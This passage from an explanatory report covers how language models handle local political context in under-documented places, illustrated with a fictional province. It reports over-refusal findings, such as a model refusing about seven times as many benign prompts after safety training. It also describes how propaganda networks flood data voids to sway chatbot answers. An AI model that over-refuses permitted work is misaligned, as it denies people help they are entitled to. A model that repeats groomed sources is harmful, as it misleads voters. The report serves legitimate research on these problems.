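Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, which mostly explains the reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants from Claude and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. It acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic trains Claude for "political even-handedness", which means engaging with competing viewpoints in equal depth. That rule is workable for the two parties' housing policies but a poor guide to the granary fire, where one side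 has an inquiry's findings and the other has a rumour. A model that has never encountered the inquiry could treat the findings and the rumour as competing viewpoints.

The public doesn't fully share AI labs' judgement on politics. When OpenAI compared people's rankings of model responses with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings based on the Model Spec, the two agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content and other contested kinds of speech.

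Models also follow some of the written rules better than others. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against such policies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met Claude's constitution 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models tended to do better at avoiding judgemental refusals and at presenting varied political opinions. This pattern suggests that GPT-4.1 tended to answer when the rules conflicted, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced those models and rewritten the policies.

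## Giving the model local context when it answers

A developer who can't retrain a model can still give it information about Kesmara when someone asks a question. The simplest way is to put a context note of a sentence or two before the request: "Kesmara is about to vote. Armed bands who spoke of 'cleaning the river' expelled the Ruvani minority in 1958." Retrieval supplies relevant documents, such as news reports or earlier fact-checks. A term guide explains local expressions, such as "stoker", to the model. The model can also ask the user for missing facts or pass the case to a reviewer who knows the place.

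A developer can correct a mistake in a note or a guide the same afternoon. Adding context to the prompt can have a large effect, since models that had misplaced political parties on a scale placed nearly all of them correctly once the prompt contained the answer. But a person or a program has to choose the right facts before the model answers.

### A short note for 4,500 Balkan comments

In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025) tested how context notes affect models' labelling of YouTube and TikTok comments. They collected 1,500 comments each in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian from 15 videos about politics, music, sport and other subjects. They labelled about half of the comments toxic, a category that covered insults, threats and demeaning jokes. Four models then labelled every comment twice, once without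 context and once with a short description of the video and the people in it.

| Model | Toxic comments missed, without and with note | Harmless comments flagged, without and with note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 811 / 480 | 332 / 467 |
| GPT-4.1 | 962 / 708 | 86 / 105 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 912 / 494 | 199 / 303 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,112 / 860 | 83 / 165 |

The share of toxic comments that a model caught rose by 11 to 18 points. The paper's text gives the average gain as 12 points, but the figures in its table average nearly 14.

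Every model also flagged more harmless comments. GPT-4.1 caught 254 more toxic comments but raised 19 more false alarms, while GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 331 more and raised 135 more false alarms. Those are good trade-offs when half the comments are toxic. If only 5% were toxic, the same error rates would mean about eight extra false alarms for each extra toxic comment GPT-3.5 Turbo caught, and about 1.5 for GPT-4.1.

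One commenter asked, "Why did they elect a sick person?" Without a note on the local context, all four models classified the comment as harmless. With a note explaining that a Serbian politician had struggled during an interview, all four flagged it, which matches the researchers' label. But knowing whom the comment was about does not settle whether it was abuse. Voters may reasonably ask whether a politician is well enough for office, and a filter that deleted the question would shield the politician from criticism.

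Notes can also mislead models. Under a football video, someone joked that a player deserved "veteran status" for a foul that had stopped a promising Serbian counter-attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini flagged the joke after reading the note. Another note described a TikTok personality who threw money in the street but left out his hairstyle, and the models got some of the comments about it wrong. A note on Kesmara that covered the election and the tannery but left out 1958 would fail in the same way.

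The researchers wrote the notes by hand and knew the videos well when they labelled the comments, so the notes probably contained the details that had shaped their own judgements. An automatic summary of each video might help less.

### A guide to local terms

Each video needs its own context note, but one entry in a term guide can serve thousands of requests. A useful entry for "stoker" would give both the ordinary meaning, a person who tends a furnace, and the ethnic one. It would also identify who uses the word against the Ruvani, include a harmless example, and give the date a Kesmaran speaker last checked it. If the entry didn't separate the two meanings, a filter could repeat the mistake Facebook made with *kalar*.

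The guide helps only if a program finds the right entry. The program may miss the entry if Kesmaran speakers change the word's ending, misspell it on purpose or replace it with a picture of a match. The entry for "clean river" would come up too often, because environmental leaflets use the phrase too. The Harvest Party can also read a public guide to see which words to stop using, though a new code word won't work until it has had time to spread among supporters.

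### The schoolteacher's banner, step by step

The schoolteacher writes in Kesmaran to a chatbot with web search. She wants a banner that reads "A clean river by spring" and two posts inviting parents to Saturday's clean-up. To warn her about the slogan, the chatbot has to get through six steps:

1. **Deciding to search.** A request for a banner contains no question of fact, so the model may start writing at once.
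2. **Writing the query.** The model may search in English for "river clean-up ideas" and lose the wording that the bands used in 1958.
3. **Getting the local pages.** *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes chatbots that answered questions about non-English news from English sources because the search returned those first. The inquiry into the granary fire may not be online at all.
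4. **Choosing among the results.** A page about the tannery resembles her request far more closely than a Ruvani memoir does.
5. **Reading the page correctly.** *SWARM* (2026) tested this step on 2,183 documents that search engines had returned for queries about pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages. Smaller models tended to mistake a page about a narrative for one that supported it. Such a model could take the memoir for Harvest Party propaganda because it quotes the slogan.
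6. **Using it in the answer.** The model has to tell her what the phrase meant, not just list the memoir as a source under two cheerful posts.

If each of the six steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would work only 53% of the time (0.9<sup>6</sup>). In practice the steps affect each other. The first is easy when a user asks directly what the slogan meant in 1958, but the schoolteacher doesn't know there is anything to ask.

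### Finding a fact-check that already exists

The rumour about the arrested Ruvani man should be easier, at least if a fact-checker has already looked into it, because the chatbot then only has to match the rumour to the fact-checker's article. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2026) tested two retrievers on this task, using 1,239 pairs of a social media post and its fact-check. A retriever is a program that turns each text into a list of numbers and ranks texts by how similar their numbers are.

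The better retriever ranked the right fact-check first for 38.8% of the posts and among the first 20 for 88.5%. Wrong matches often received similarity scores as high as right ones, so a developer can't remove them by setting a minimum score. The benefit of having a language model judge whether the results were relevant depended on the model. With Qwen3 8B, the right fact-check came first for 63.1% of the posts, compared with 38.9% with Llama 3.1 8B.

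The retrieved claims also leaned toward famous subjects, a tendency that Vykopal and colleagues call retrieval bias. COVID-19 and vaccines made up 23.0% of the posts but 49.5% of the retrieved claims, while politics made up 22.4% of the posts and 8.7% of the claims. The text that most often ranked first, for 12 posts, was a fragment of web-page code. Some of the skew may come from the collection, if it holds more fact-checks on the pandemic than on politics. A chatbot that relied on these results would have the same skew, and could answer a question about the Kesmaran warehouse with a well-known fact-check of a fire somewhere else.

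The team then examined language bias by having six open-weight models decide whether posts and fact-checks matched, using 16,000 pairs in 20 languages. When the prompt didn't explain the task, translating it from English lowered the average score by 4.0 points out of 100. When the prompt did describe the task, the translated versions scored 2.0 points higher than the English ones. Developers can therefore remove much of this bias by describing the task. It was harder to improve matching between posts and fact-checks in different languages, which places without their own fact-checkers depend on. With English instructions, the models averaged 67.2 when the post and fact-check were in the same language and 61.0 when they were not.

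Every post in the retrieval test had a fact-check to find. Last month's rumour in Kesmara probably has none.

### Does looking things up narrow the regional gap?

In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2024 on 600 statements, half of them false, with 100 from each of six world regions. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "unclear" without explanation. They answered first from memory, then as agents that could look up Wikipedia pages, and finally with the news article or fact-check each statement came from. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for the Global North (North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific), followed by the Global South (Africa, Latin America and the Middle East).

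| Model | Memory | Wikipedia | Right article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7 / 55.3 | 42.3 / 23.3 | 99.7 / 97.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0 / 77.7 | 63.0 / 34.0 | 99.0 / 98.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0 / 75.3 | 88.3 / 72.0 | 99.7 / 98.3 |

Giving the models the right article nearly closed the gap, but this is a best case, because the article for a false statement was the fact-check that had debunked it. Giving them Wikipedia widened the gap from 14 to 29 points for Claude and from 14 to 16 for Llama, and left it at 19 for GPT-4o. Claude's score on African statements fell from 66% to 24%.

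Coelho and colleagues describe GPT-4o and Claude with Wikipedia as worse than random guessing between true and false. That is a harsh reading, because they counted every "unclear" as an error. Their counts can be sorted differently:

| Model and setup | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, memory | 390 | 26 | 184 | 94% |
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 197 | 7 | 396 | 97% |
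| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, memory | 509 | 42 | 49 | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wikipedia | 291 | 24 | 285 | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, memory | 493 | 100 | 7 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Wikipedia | 481 | 95 | 24 | 84% |

Wikipedia did not make the models' verdicts less accurate, but it made GPT-4o and Claude decline to give one far more often, perhaps because they treated a claim's absence from Wikipedia as a reason for doubt. GPT-4o called a false statement true only 4 times with Wikipedia, compared with 21 times from memory, which is an improvement for someone worried about spreading rumours.

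With Wikipedia, however, Claude's caution led it to give 218 fewer right answers and only 18 fewer wrong ones. It would have done about as well by declining at random. An encyclopedia that leaves out most local events gives a model little basis for telling a false local claim from a true one.

### Missing, vague and contradictory evidence

Even a successful search can return pages that don't settle the question. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested what models do in that situation, using party positions from the official voting guides for the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where a party stood on an issue and supplied a passage containing the answer. In other versions, they removed the passage, made it vague, added a passage that contradicted it, mixed it in with many irrelevant ones, or replaced it with an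 opposing party's position. Three smaller models checked whether each answer represented the evidence accurately, avoided taking sides and expressed the right degree of certainty.

For the German parties, the models passed 97% of these checks when the evidence was clear, and irrelevant passages made almost no difference. They passed 86% when the evidence was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it was contradictory.

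GPT-5.4 always declined to answer when the evidence was missing. Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that they had no evidence, but then often answered from memory. Those answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. These rates are less reassuring than they look because both models finished training close to the elections and the parties were nationally prominent. A model answering from memory about the Harvest Party would have much less information to draw on.

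Vague evidence misled the models more. They pointed out its limits in only 61% of answers, and in the rest they often gave the party a clearer position than the passage supported. When two passages disagreed about a German party, GPT and Qwen often adopted the first one, while Claude tended to mention both without fully explaining either.

The results for newer parties are the most relevant to small places. BSW is a German party founded in 2024, and BBB is a Dutch farmers' party founded in 2019. When the evidence about either party conflicted, the models typically merged it into a single position without mentioning the conflict. Peters and colleagues suspect that the models knew too little about these parties to notice that something was wrong. Knowing little also helped when evidence about BSW was missing, because the models were less inclined to answer from memory. The explanation that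 the models knew little is an inference from the pattern of answers, and the BSW results cover only 17 of the 38 German issues.

Suppose the Harvest Party's programme promises "a home for every resident", while its leader says in a speech that the east bank belongs to Kesmarans. A model that merged the two into one summary might report that the party supports housing with some conditions. A voter wouldn't learn about the speech, even though the model had retrieved it.

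Models also softened the parties' language, and in the German test GPT-5.4 softened it most. A summary that politely turned "clean the east bank" into "improve conditions along the river" would leave out the words that matter to a Ruvani reader. The judge models disagreed most about this kind of softening, and no human checked their scores.

### Who writes about places that few people write about

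The main objection to retrieval is that a poorly documented place has few reliable pages to find. When good sources barely cover a topic, a search returns whatever else exists. Researchers call this a data void. The Harvest Party could fill Kesmara's data void with a few dozen articles.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the Pravda network, the best-known attempt at LLM grooming, which means publishing in large volume to influence language models. A French government agency exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 websites. It published over 3.6 million articles that year.

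Estimates of how well LLM grooming works vary widely with the questions asked. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 in April 2025 with 13 English prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims, repeating each prompt to obtain 416 answers in total. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations were in answers about narrow claims that the mainstream press had not covered, so the team blames data voids more than grooming. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without endorsing its claims, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation.

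GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test on topics deliberately chosen because they had such voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. "Contested" is a broad category, and the topics were chosen to be hard, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. But a question about the Kesmaran warehouse would be much closer to GDI's topics than to a question about NATO.

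Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) studied Latvia's 2026 election in *LLM grooming, measured* and found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The share of these sources did not rise as the election approached. When people asked in Russian, the chatbots used Russian state media even though better pages existed, so data voids don't fully explain the problem. Adding good articles would do little to fix this unless the companies also changed how their products select sources.

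The choice among large western European languages seems to matter less. In a study published in October 2025, ISD found mostly English-language Russian sources in 12 of 60 results for Spanish and Italian, compared with 9 of 60 for German and French.

Evidence from smaller languages is thinner. NORDIS found that chatbots answering in Finnish, Danish, Swedish and Norwegian linked to Pravda sites without a warning, though this doesn't show how often it happens. In its small Latvian test, Re:Baltica found Kremlin claims in a Wikipedia article that ChatGPT had used, a source that a filter for propaganda sites would not have blocked. Some of the false statements in such articles cited pages that no longer existed.

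Governments can fill the void openly, through state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) analyses 118 million articles from state media in 114 languages. News from outlets under state editorial control was over-represented in the web data for Belarusian and Uyghur. When AI systems retrieved from state media, their answers became less accurate and varied more between languages, especially when the outlets were aimed at foreign audiences. In a language like Kesmaran, the provincial government and the neighbouring country might together have produced most of what a search can find.

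GDI suggests a regularly updated list of hostile sites for models to exclude. A list would block known sites, but not one that the Harvest Party registers next week. It would also block ordinary reporting on the listed sites. For example, the Latvian outlet bb.lv, which the Riga researchers classed as following Kremlin narratives, published *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026). The article reports NewsGuard's count of 370 sites in the Pravda network, 286 of them active in April 2026. Labelling a source, as in "According to the Harvest Party's website", keeps such information available and is more informative for readers than leaving it out or giving an unexplained link.

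Labels work only if the model attaches them. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without naming their source, and just over half rebutted them.

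### Declining, asking and handing over

When the search finds nothing reliable, the model can abstain, meaning that it declines to give a verdict and says why. Whether it should depends on the stakes. If a right answer is worth *v*, a wrong one does harm *h*, and the model has probability *p* of being right, answering is better than abstaining only when

*p* > *h* / (*v* + *h*)

A wrong polling date can make someone miss their chance to vote. If a wrong date does nine times as much harm as a right date does good, the model should be more than 90% sure of a date before giving it. This rule requires a realistic estimate of the probability that the date is right, which a model is least likely to have for places it has seen little text about.

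Comparing answers across languages can give a rough estimate. A developer can have the model answer the same question in Kesmaran, English and the neighbouring country's language, and train or instruct it to abstain when the answers differ. If the Kesmaran answer says that the Ruvani left and the neighbour's says that bands expelled them, the difference at least shows that the events are disputed. Agreement proves less, because a model can give the same false answer in several languages, as models seemed to on many questions about Ghana.

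The model can also get local knowledge by asking the user, who may be the only one in the conversation who has any. It is better to ask the schoolteacher "Has this slogan been used in Kesmaran politics before?" than "Do you intend any harm?" She may know the answer or ask a colleague. A party worker would say the slogan hadn't been used even if it had, and models often accept false statements about local norms, so the model should give a "yes" much more weight than a "no".

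Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic propose using the model's confidence to select borderline cases for human moderators. Judging by the fact-checking results, the moderators' workload would depend heavily on the model. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o would have sent them 396 of the 600 statements and got only 7 of the rest wrong. Llama would have sent them 24 and got 95 of the rest wrong, and moderators would not have seen those errors because the model had not marked the statements as doubtful.

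A Ruvani woman who asks a chatbot for help with a letter about 1958 may not want a reviewer in Kesmara to read it, especially one who votes for the Harvest Party. For most requests, local reviewers could do more good by keeping the term guide and the list of trusted sources up to date, which would not require reading anyone's messages.

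## Training models for local judgment

Term guides and search can give a model the facts about what happened on the east bank only if a program finds the right entry in time. Training could build some local judgment into the model, so that the schoolteacher gets a warning even when the prompt doesn't mention 1958. Training could change four things.

| What training could change | Material that might teach it | Result in Kesmara |
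|---|---|---|
| Language ability | Ordinary Kesmaran text | The model follows a pun on "stoker" |
| Stored regional facts | Local newspapers, memoirs, the inquiry into the granary fire | It can say what the bands called the expulsion |
| The link between a fact and caution | Requests paired with answers that use the fact | It brings up 1958 when someone asks for a banner |
| The habit of admitting ignorance | Questions it can't answer, paired with answers that admit this | It says it doesn't know whether the slogan has a history |

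Most published methods teach a model which facts call for caution, usually just by training it to refuse requests that openly state a harmful purpose.

### Language ability and stored facts

More training in a language improves a model's comprehension but not necessarily its judgment. Models built for one country detected few of that country's sensitivities, and the Ukrainian-oriented Lapa could be worse than the original Gemma at resisting Russian narratives.

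*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi et al., 2026) found a similar split in ten African languages. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, which has extra training in African languages, was the best open-weight model at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an F1 score of 90.6. But its answers to such prompts scored only 55.1 out of 100 for handling of risk, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 77.4 for the same prompts in English. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, though it comes from the same company as the judge.

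Training a model on a new language can also damage its existing safeguards. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, including one in which such training made models less safe even though all the new text was harmless. A developer who teaches a model Kesmaran may therefore have to repeat its safety training.

There is less evidence on whether training teaches models more facts about a region, because the studies described below measured only how models handled requests.

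### From one English request to 660

To train refusal in a smaller language, a developer needs harmful requests in that language. Native speakers are expensive to recruit for such work, and well-trained models often refuse to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid the second problem by taking out the harmful words first:

1. Gemma 4 31B replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled blanks. If the request is for a leaflet blaming a minority for a crime, "group" and "event" become blanks.
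2. Gemma translates this template, which is harmless by itself, and writes two paraphrases of it. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks the results.
3. Gemma fills the blanks in each template with harmful terms that would make sense in any country, up to five times.
4. It also fills them with harmless terms, so that the leaflet might blame frost for a poor harvest. These benign controls are meant to stop a model from refusing everything that is worded like a harmful request.
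5. For some templates, it uses names and expressions from the place itself. In Kesmara, the group might be the Ruvani and the event the granary fire.

One English request can produce up to 660 harmful versions, using three templates, five fillings and 44 languages. The team started with 2,500 requests and ended with about 1.8 million prompts, including 207,000 benign controls and 97,000 localized prompts. They kept every version of 500 original requests out of training. They built a separate test in 60 languages from 200 other requests.

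Safety experts fluent in 11 of the languages checked a sample. They found the prompts natural and culturally fitting, and agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones. Many of the prompts labeled benign still seemed harmful to them.

### What the training changed

Neuwinger and colleagues first trained models to imitate good answers, which were refusals for harmful prompts and useful replies for benign ones. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives a model a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻ to the same request *x*. Training reduces

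loss = −log σ(*β* log [π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − *β* log [π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)])

where π is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before DPO, and *β* is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer more strongly than it did at the start.

Each cell below lists percentages before training, after imitation, and after imitation and DPO. The first two columns come from the 60-language test, and the last from a standard set of school maths problems in English.

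| Model | Harmful responses | False refusals | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 / 3.0 / 1.4 | 10.3 / 13.4 / 6.3 | 63.3 / 50.3 / 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 / 3.0 / 1.3 | 23.2 / 13.5 / 6.0 | 80.2 / 72.8 / 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 / 4.3 / 2.9 | 2.7 / 28.4 / 19.8 | 83.0 / 75.6 / 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 / 1.7 / 2.0 | 4.5 / 14.1 / 5.3 | 84.0 / 67.9 / 68.5 |

All four models gave fewer harmful responses after training. The two Apertus models also refused fewer benign prompts, while Olmo refused about seven times as many as before. Since the experts disputed about a third of the benign labels, some of Olmo's extra refusals were probably right. Every model also solved fewer maths problems after the training.

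The gains were nearly as large in languages absent from the training data, so Kesmaran speakers might benefit even without Kesmaran training examples. But the prompts in the new languages came from the same kind of template and stated their harmful purpose, so the result doesn't show that a model would recognise coded local language.

### Do local examples add anything?

Translation alone exposed many failures. Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful responses to none of the 200 original English requests, but to 13.7% of the translated prompts and 11.9% of the localized ones. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell instead, from 13.0% in English to 5.3% after translation and 2.6% after localization.

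Localized prompts were less likely than translated ones to get a harmful response from five of the seven leading models compared, perhaps because naming a real extremist group makes the purpose more obvious. But they also exposed failures that the translated prompts missed. When Neuwinger and colleagues changed only the names in each request, fewer than half of the requests that got a harmful response in either version got one in both, and roughly a quarter got one only with local names.

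In one German example, Olmo 3 7B refused five general versions of a request for a call to harassment. It complied with a localized version that named a real far-right movement and used that movement's derogatory term for naturalised citizens. After training, it refused that version. The localized request was also reworded, so the local terms may not be the only reason the model first complied.

The main results compare models trained on the whole mixture with untrained ones. Localized prompts made up only about 5% of the collection, and their contribution to the improvement is unknown.

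*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., June 2024) reports an experiment that did separate local examples from the rest. Native speakers wrote 7,419 harmful prompts in eight languages and labelled each harm as global, if people anywhere would recognise it, or local, if recognising it takes cultural or historical knowledge. About a third of the prompts were local. One, in Filipino, assumed that the Badjao, an indigenous people, should not receive an education.

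The team used some of these prompts to generate training data in six languages for an 8-billion-parameter Aya model. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after imitation and DPO. The figures for the untrained model are calculated from the published reductions.

| Harms in the training examples | Local test prompts | Global test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | about 26 | about 36 |
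| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on local harms alone worked best, even against global harms. This suggests that a model can learn something general from particular local cases, which is encouraging for places absent from training. But adding global examples to the local ones made the results worse, which is hard to explain, and local examples had a much smaller advantage when the team used imitation without DPO. GPT-4 scored the responses and may have missed many harmful ones. In a sample from the model trained on both kinds of examples, human raters judged 30.5% of the responses harmful, while GPT-4 judged 14.4% harmful. Differences of three to five points between training sets are small compared with this 16-point gap.

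### Who supplies the local facts

Neuwinger and colleagues used cultural cards for the localized prompts. Each card lists a place's social groups, organisations, historical events, public figures and charged expressions. They made cards for 58 of the 60 languages, leaving out English and Zulu. Gemma wrote the cards and Gemini 3.6 Flash checked them. The researchers reviewed by hand only the cards in a few languages they knew.

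The cards supplied between 19 and 68 entries for each of the 43 non-English languages in the training collection. Swahili, spoken in several countries, had 19 entries, and five of those accounted for 77% of the local terms in its prompts.

A card will leave out any local knowledge its writer lacks. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered only about 43% of the region-embedded questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* after adjusting for lucky guesses, even in the original languages. The cards do include some coded expressions, such as the German far-right term, but journalists and researchers have written a great deal about the German far right. A Kesmaran card might well list the Ruvani and the expulsion but leave out "cleaning the river". Gemini could correct a misspelled name on that card without detecting the missing phrase.

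Local people can supply such facts. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid et al., 2025) describes a project by Google and Uganda's Makerere University that trained 259 professionals in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda, including nurses, teachers, clergy and lawyers. Of these, 155 used an Android app to write 8,091 queries that they thought likely to draw an unsafe response from a model. The queries mention local customs and stereotypes that seldom appear outside encyclopedias.

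Even this project supplied little of what Kesmara would need. More than 60% of the queries were in English, and the rest were in six African languages. About 44% concerned health or education. Experienced professionals were often too busy to take part, and younger ones wrote slightly weaker queries. The team also struggled to check queries in Luganda and Igbo, which have few digital dictionaries.

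Some participants in Uganda feared repercussions for writing about sexual orientation. Rashid and colleagues warn that experts may also avoid queries that question people in authority. A Kesmaran lecturer whose university depends on the provincial government might leave out the slogan that is most important for training a model.

### The same setting with two purposes

The template method's benign controls replace the harmful terms with harmless ones rather than keeping a local group's name and changing what the user wants to do. A model trained on them could learn to treat any mention of the Ruvani as a warning sign and refuse to help a Ruvani student.

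*AfriGuard* (October 2026) comes closer to what Kesmara needs. Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in particular African countries, and three native speakers judged whether each was plausible and culturally authentic. Grok then wrote two harmful and two legitimate prompts for each scenario, varying the purpose but not the setting. After machine translation and human review, the dataset had nearly 2,000 prompts in each of ten languages, with about half reserved for testing on new scenarios. The native speakers could reject false scenarios, but their task did not include adding scenarios that Grok had missed.

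Azime and colleagues also tested whether explicitly teaching models the reasons for an answer helps. They trained some models only on prompts and good responses, and trained others to also state whether each prompt was safe and which category of harm it involved.

Tiny Aya Earth's F1 score for telling safe from unsafe prompts in African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8 with plain examples and to 86.4 with labels. Both versions also gave better responses, often replacing garbled text with a proper refusal or a redirection. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B's responses improved with plain examples but got worse with labels, even in English. Naming the danger first therefore doesn't reliably improve the answer, at least in small models.

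### Written rules in ten African languages

Developers can also put local judgment into written rules that a model reads as it works. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo et al., 2026) used GPT-5 to turn Amplify queries into policies of five to eight rules, each suited to a country and a topic. Other models wrote one conversation in which a chatbot followed the rules and another in which it broke them. The team translated the policies and conversations into ten African languages and tested whether 15 models could tell which conversations broke the rules.

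The table gives average F1 scores, calculated from the published results.

| Kind of model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven general models | 97.5 | 79.9 | 73.1 |
| Three safety models that read the rules | 91.5 | 78.0 | 68.5 |
| Five safety models with built-in categories | 59.2 | 41.4 | 41.8 |

General models outscored specialized ones, mainly because five of the specialized models can't take new rules as input and have to apply their own categories. One safety model that can, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, scored 78.3 when everything was in an African language, second of 15 models behind DeepSeek 3.1 (80.6). The 120-billion-parameter version scored 52.0, well below the general model it came from. Abdullahi and colleagues suspect that heavy safety training in English made it somewhat less flexible in other languages.

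Most models did better with English rules than with translated ones, possibly because the machine translations were poor. A developer might therefore write the rules for Kesmara in English but quote "cleaning the river" in Kesmaran. In the all-English test, politics had the highest error rate of any subject at 6.5%, only slightly above education at 5.3%.

The local experts wrote the original queries, but the rules came from GPT-5. A native speaker checked 20 translated policies and conversations in each of four languages. The study didn't train any models on the rules, so it shows how well models follow a policy they are given, not whether they can learn its purpose and apply it elsewhere.

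### Other methods and how well researchers measured them

Lemofouet and colleagues describe three approaches. The first is to change the training data. A filter for Singapore, trained on local categories of harm and the mixed English used there, beat commercial filters across 17 tests, while adding translated training data made it worse. The second is to change what training rewards, or to teach a filter to write out its reasoning. One such filter, trained on only 1,000 examples, beat larger classifiers. The third is to edit the model directly, for instance by copying layers that matter for safety from a model trained in a well-resourced language.

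These methods can make models easier to attack. When researchers trained models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, the success rate of attacks rose by up to 16.6 percentage points because some of the copied refusals were ambiguous. Removing the ambiguous refusals made the increase smaller.

*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe* (Banerjee and Mukherjee, 2026) reports that preference training on material about 11 cultures cut Mistral-7B's harmful responses from 71.96% to 3.07%. The overview gives no false refusal rate, and a model that refused every question would score even better on this measure. It also notes a lack of datasets on sensitivities such as local historical taboos, the category that includes "cleaning the river".

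Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that researchers have barely validated these methods for African languages, and that existing tests cover almost no culturally specific harms. The review includes only publications in English, so it may have missed local work.

### Rules, examples and explained principles

A rule might require a model to mention 1958 whenever someone in Kesmara asks for material about a clean river. Anyone can check whether the model follows it, but the rule is useless in the next province. A broader rule, to warn users about slogans that once accompanied an expulsion, applies everywhere, but the model can follow it only in places whose history it has learned.

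Examples can teach a pattern that nobody has put into words. After seeing many old slogans with suitable warnings, a model may learn to consider how a phrase was used in the past. It may also learn a cruder rule, such as refusing when it sees a minority name, and both could score the same on similar examples. There is fairly good evidence that training on examples carries over to new languages for openly harmful requests, but little evidence that it does for coded ones.

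An explained principle includes its reason, for example that a phrase people once used while driving out their neighbours can frighten those neighbours' children, whatever the present speaker means by it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies mostly on such explanations, and OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. A principle may help with places absent from training by prompting the model to check whether a slogan has a history, even when it knows of none. But principles leave more room for argument, and a party worker could insist that nobody remembers the old meaning.

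Nobody seems to have tested this advantage. *AfriGuard* makes the closest comparison, but its result depended on the model, and its labels gave a category of harm without explaining why it mattered. A proper test would train separate copies of one model on rules, examples and explained principles about the same set of countries, then test every copy on a country left out of training. Some trials would have to supply the relevant local facts. Otherwise, a failure could mean that the model lacked either judgment or the facts it needed.

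These methods also do little to teach a model to admit ignorance, because their training examples mostly reward either helping or refusing. A developer could quiz a model about a place and then, for the subjects it got wrong, train it to prefer answers that admit it doesn't know. The examples would have to match what the model knows, because examples from a model that knew less would teach it to deny knowledge it has.

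### Facts that go out of date

Local facts trained into a model may be wrong by the next election. The Harvest Party can change its slogan much faster than developers can retrain a model. Aakanksha and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed collection can't keep up with changing harms. Machine-written cards have the same problem because the model that writes them also has a training cutoff.

The objection is strong for polling dates, candidates and new code words, which a developer should supply through retrieval or written rules. It is weak for the events of 1958, because the bands' name for the expulsion won't change before the next election. A model trained on that name can recognise a new slogan built on it. The habit of checking whether a slogan has a history should stay useful even longer, because it doesn't depend on any particular slogan.

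Local usage of a word can change after a model is trained. If young Ruvani began to call themselves "stokers" with pride, a model trained to treat the word as a slur might refuse to help them write a song that uses it. A developer could add a new entry to the term guide, but this would work only if the model followed the entry over its training. The studies described here tested models soon after training them, so they don't show how well the training works once local usage changes.

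## Testing a model for one country or language

A developer who has trained a model for Kesmara needs to test whether the training worked. Translating an English test is easiest, but the translated test would mostly measure how the model handles American politics in Kesmaran. A localized test is harder to make because someone who knows the province has to supply the local figures, institutions and disputes.

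### What a translated test leaves out

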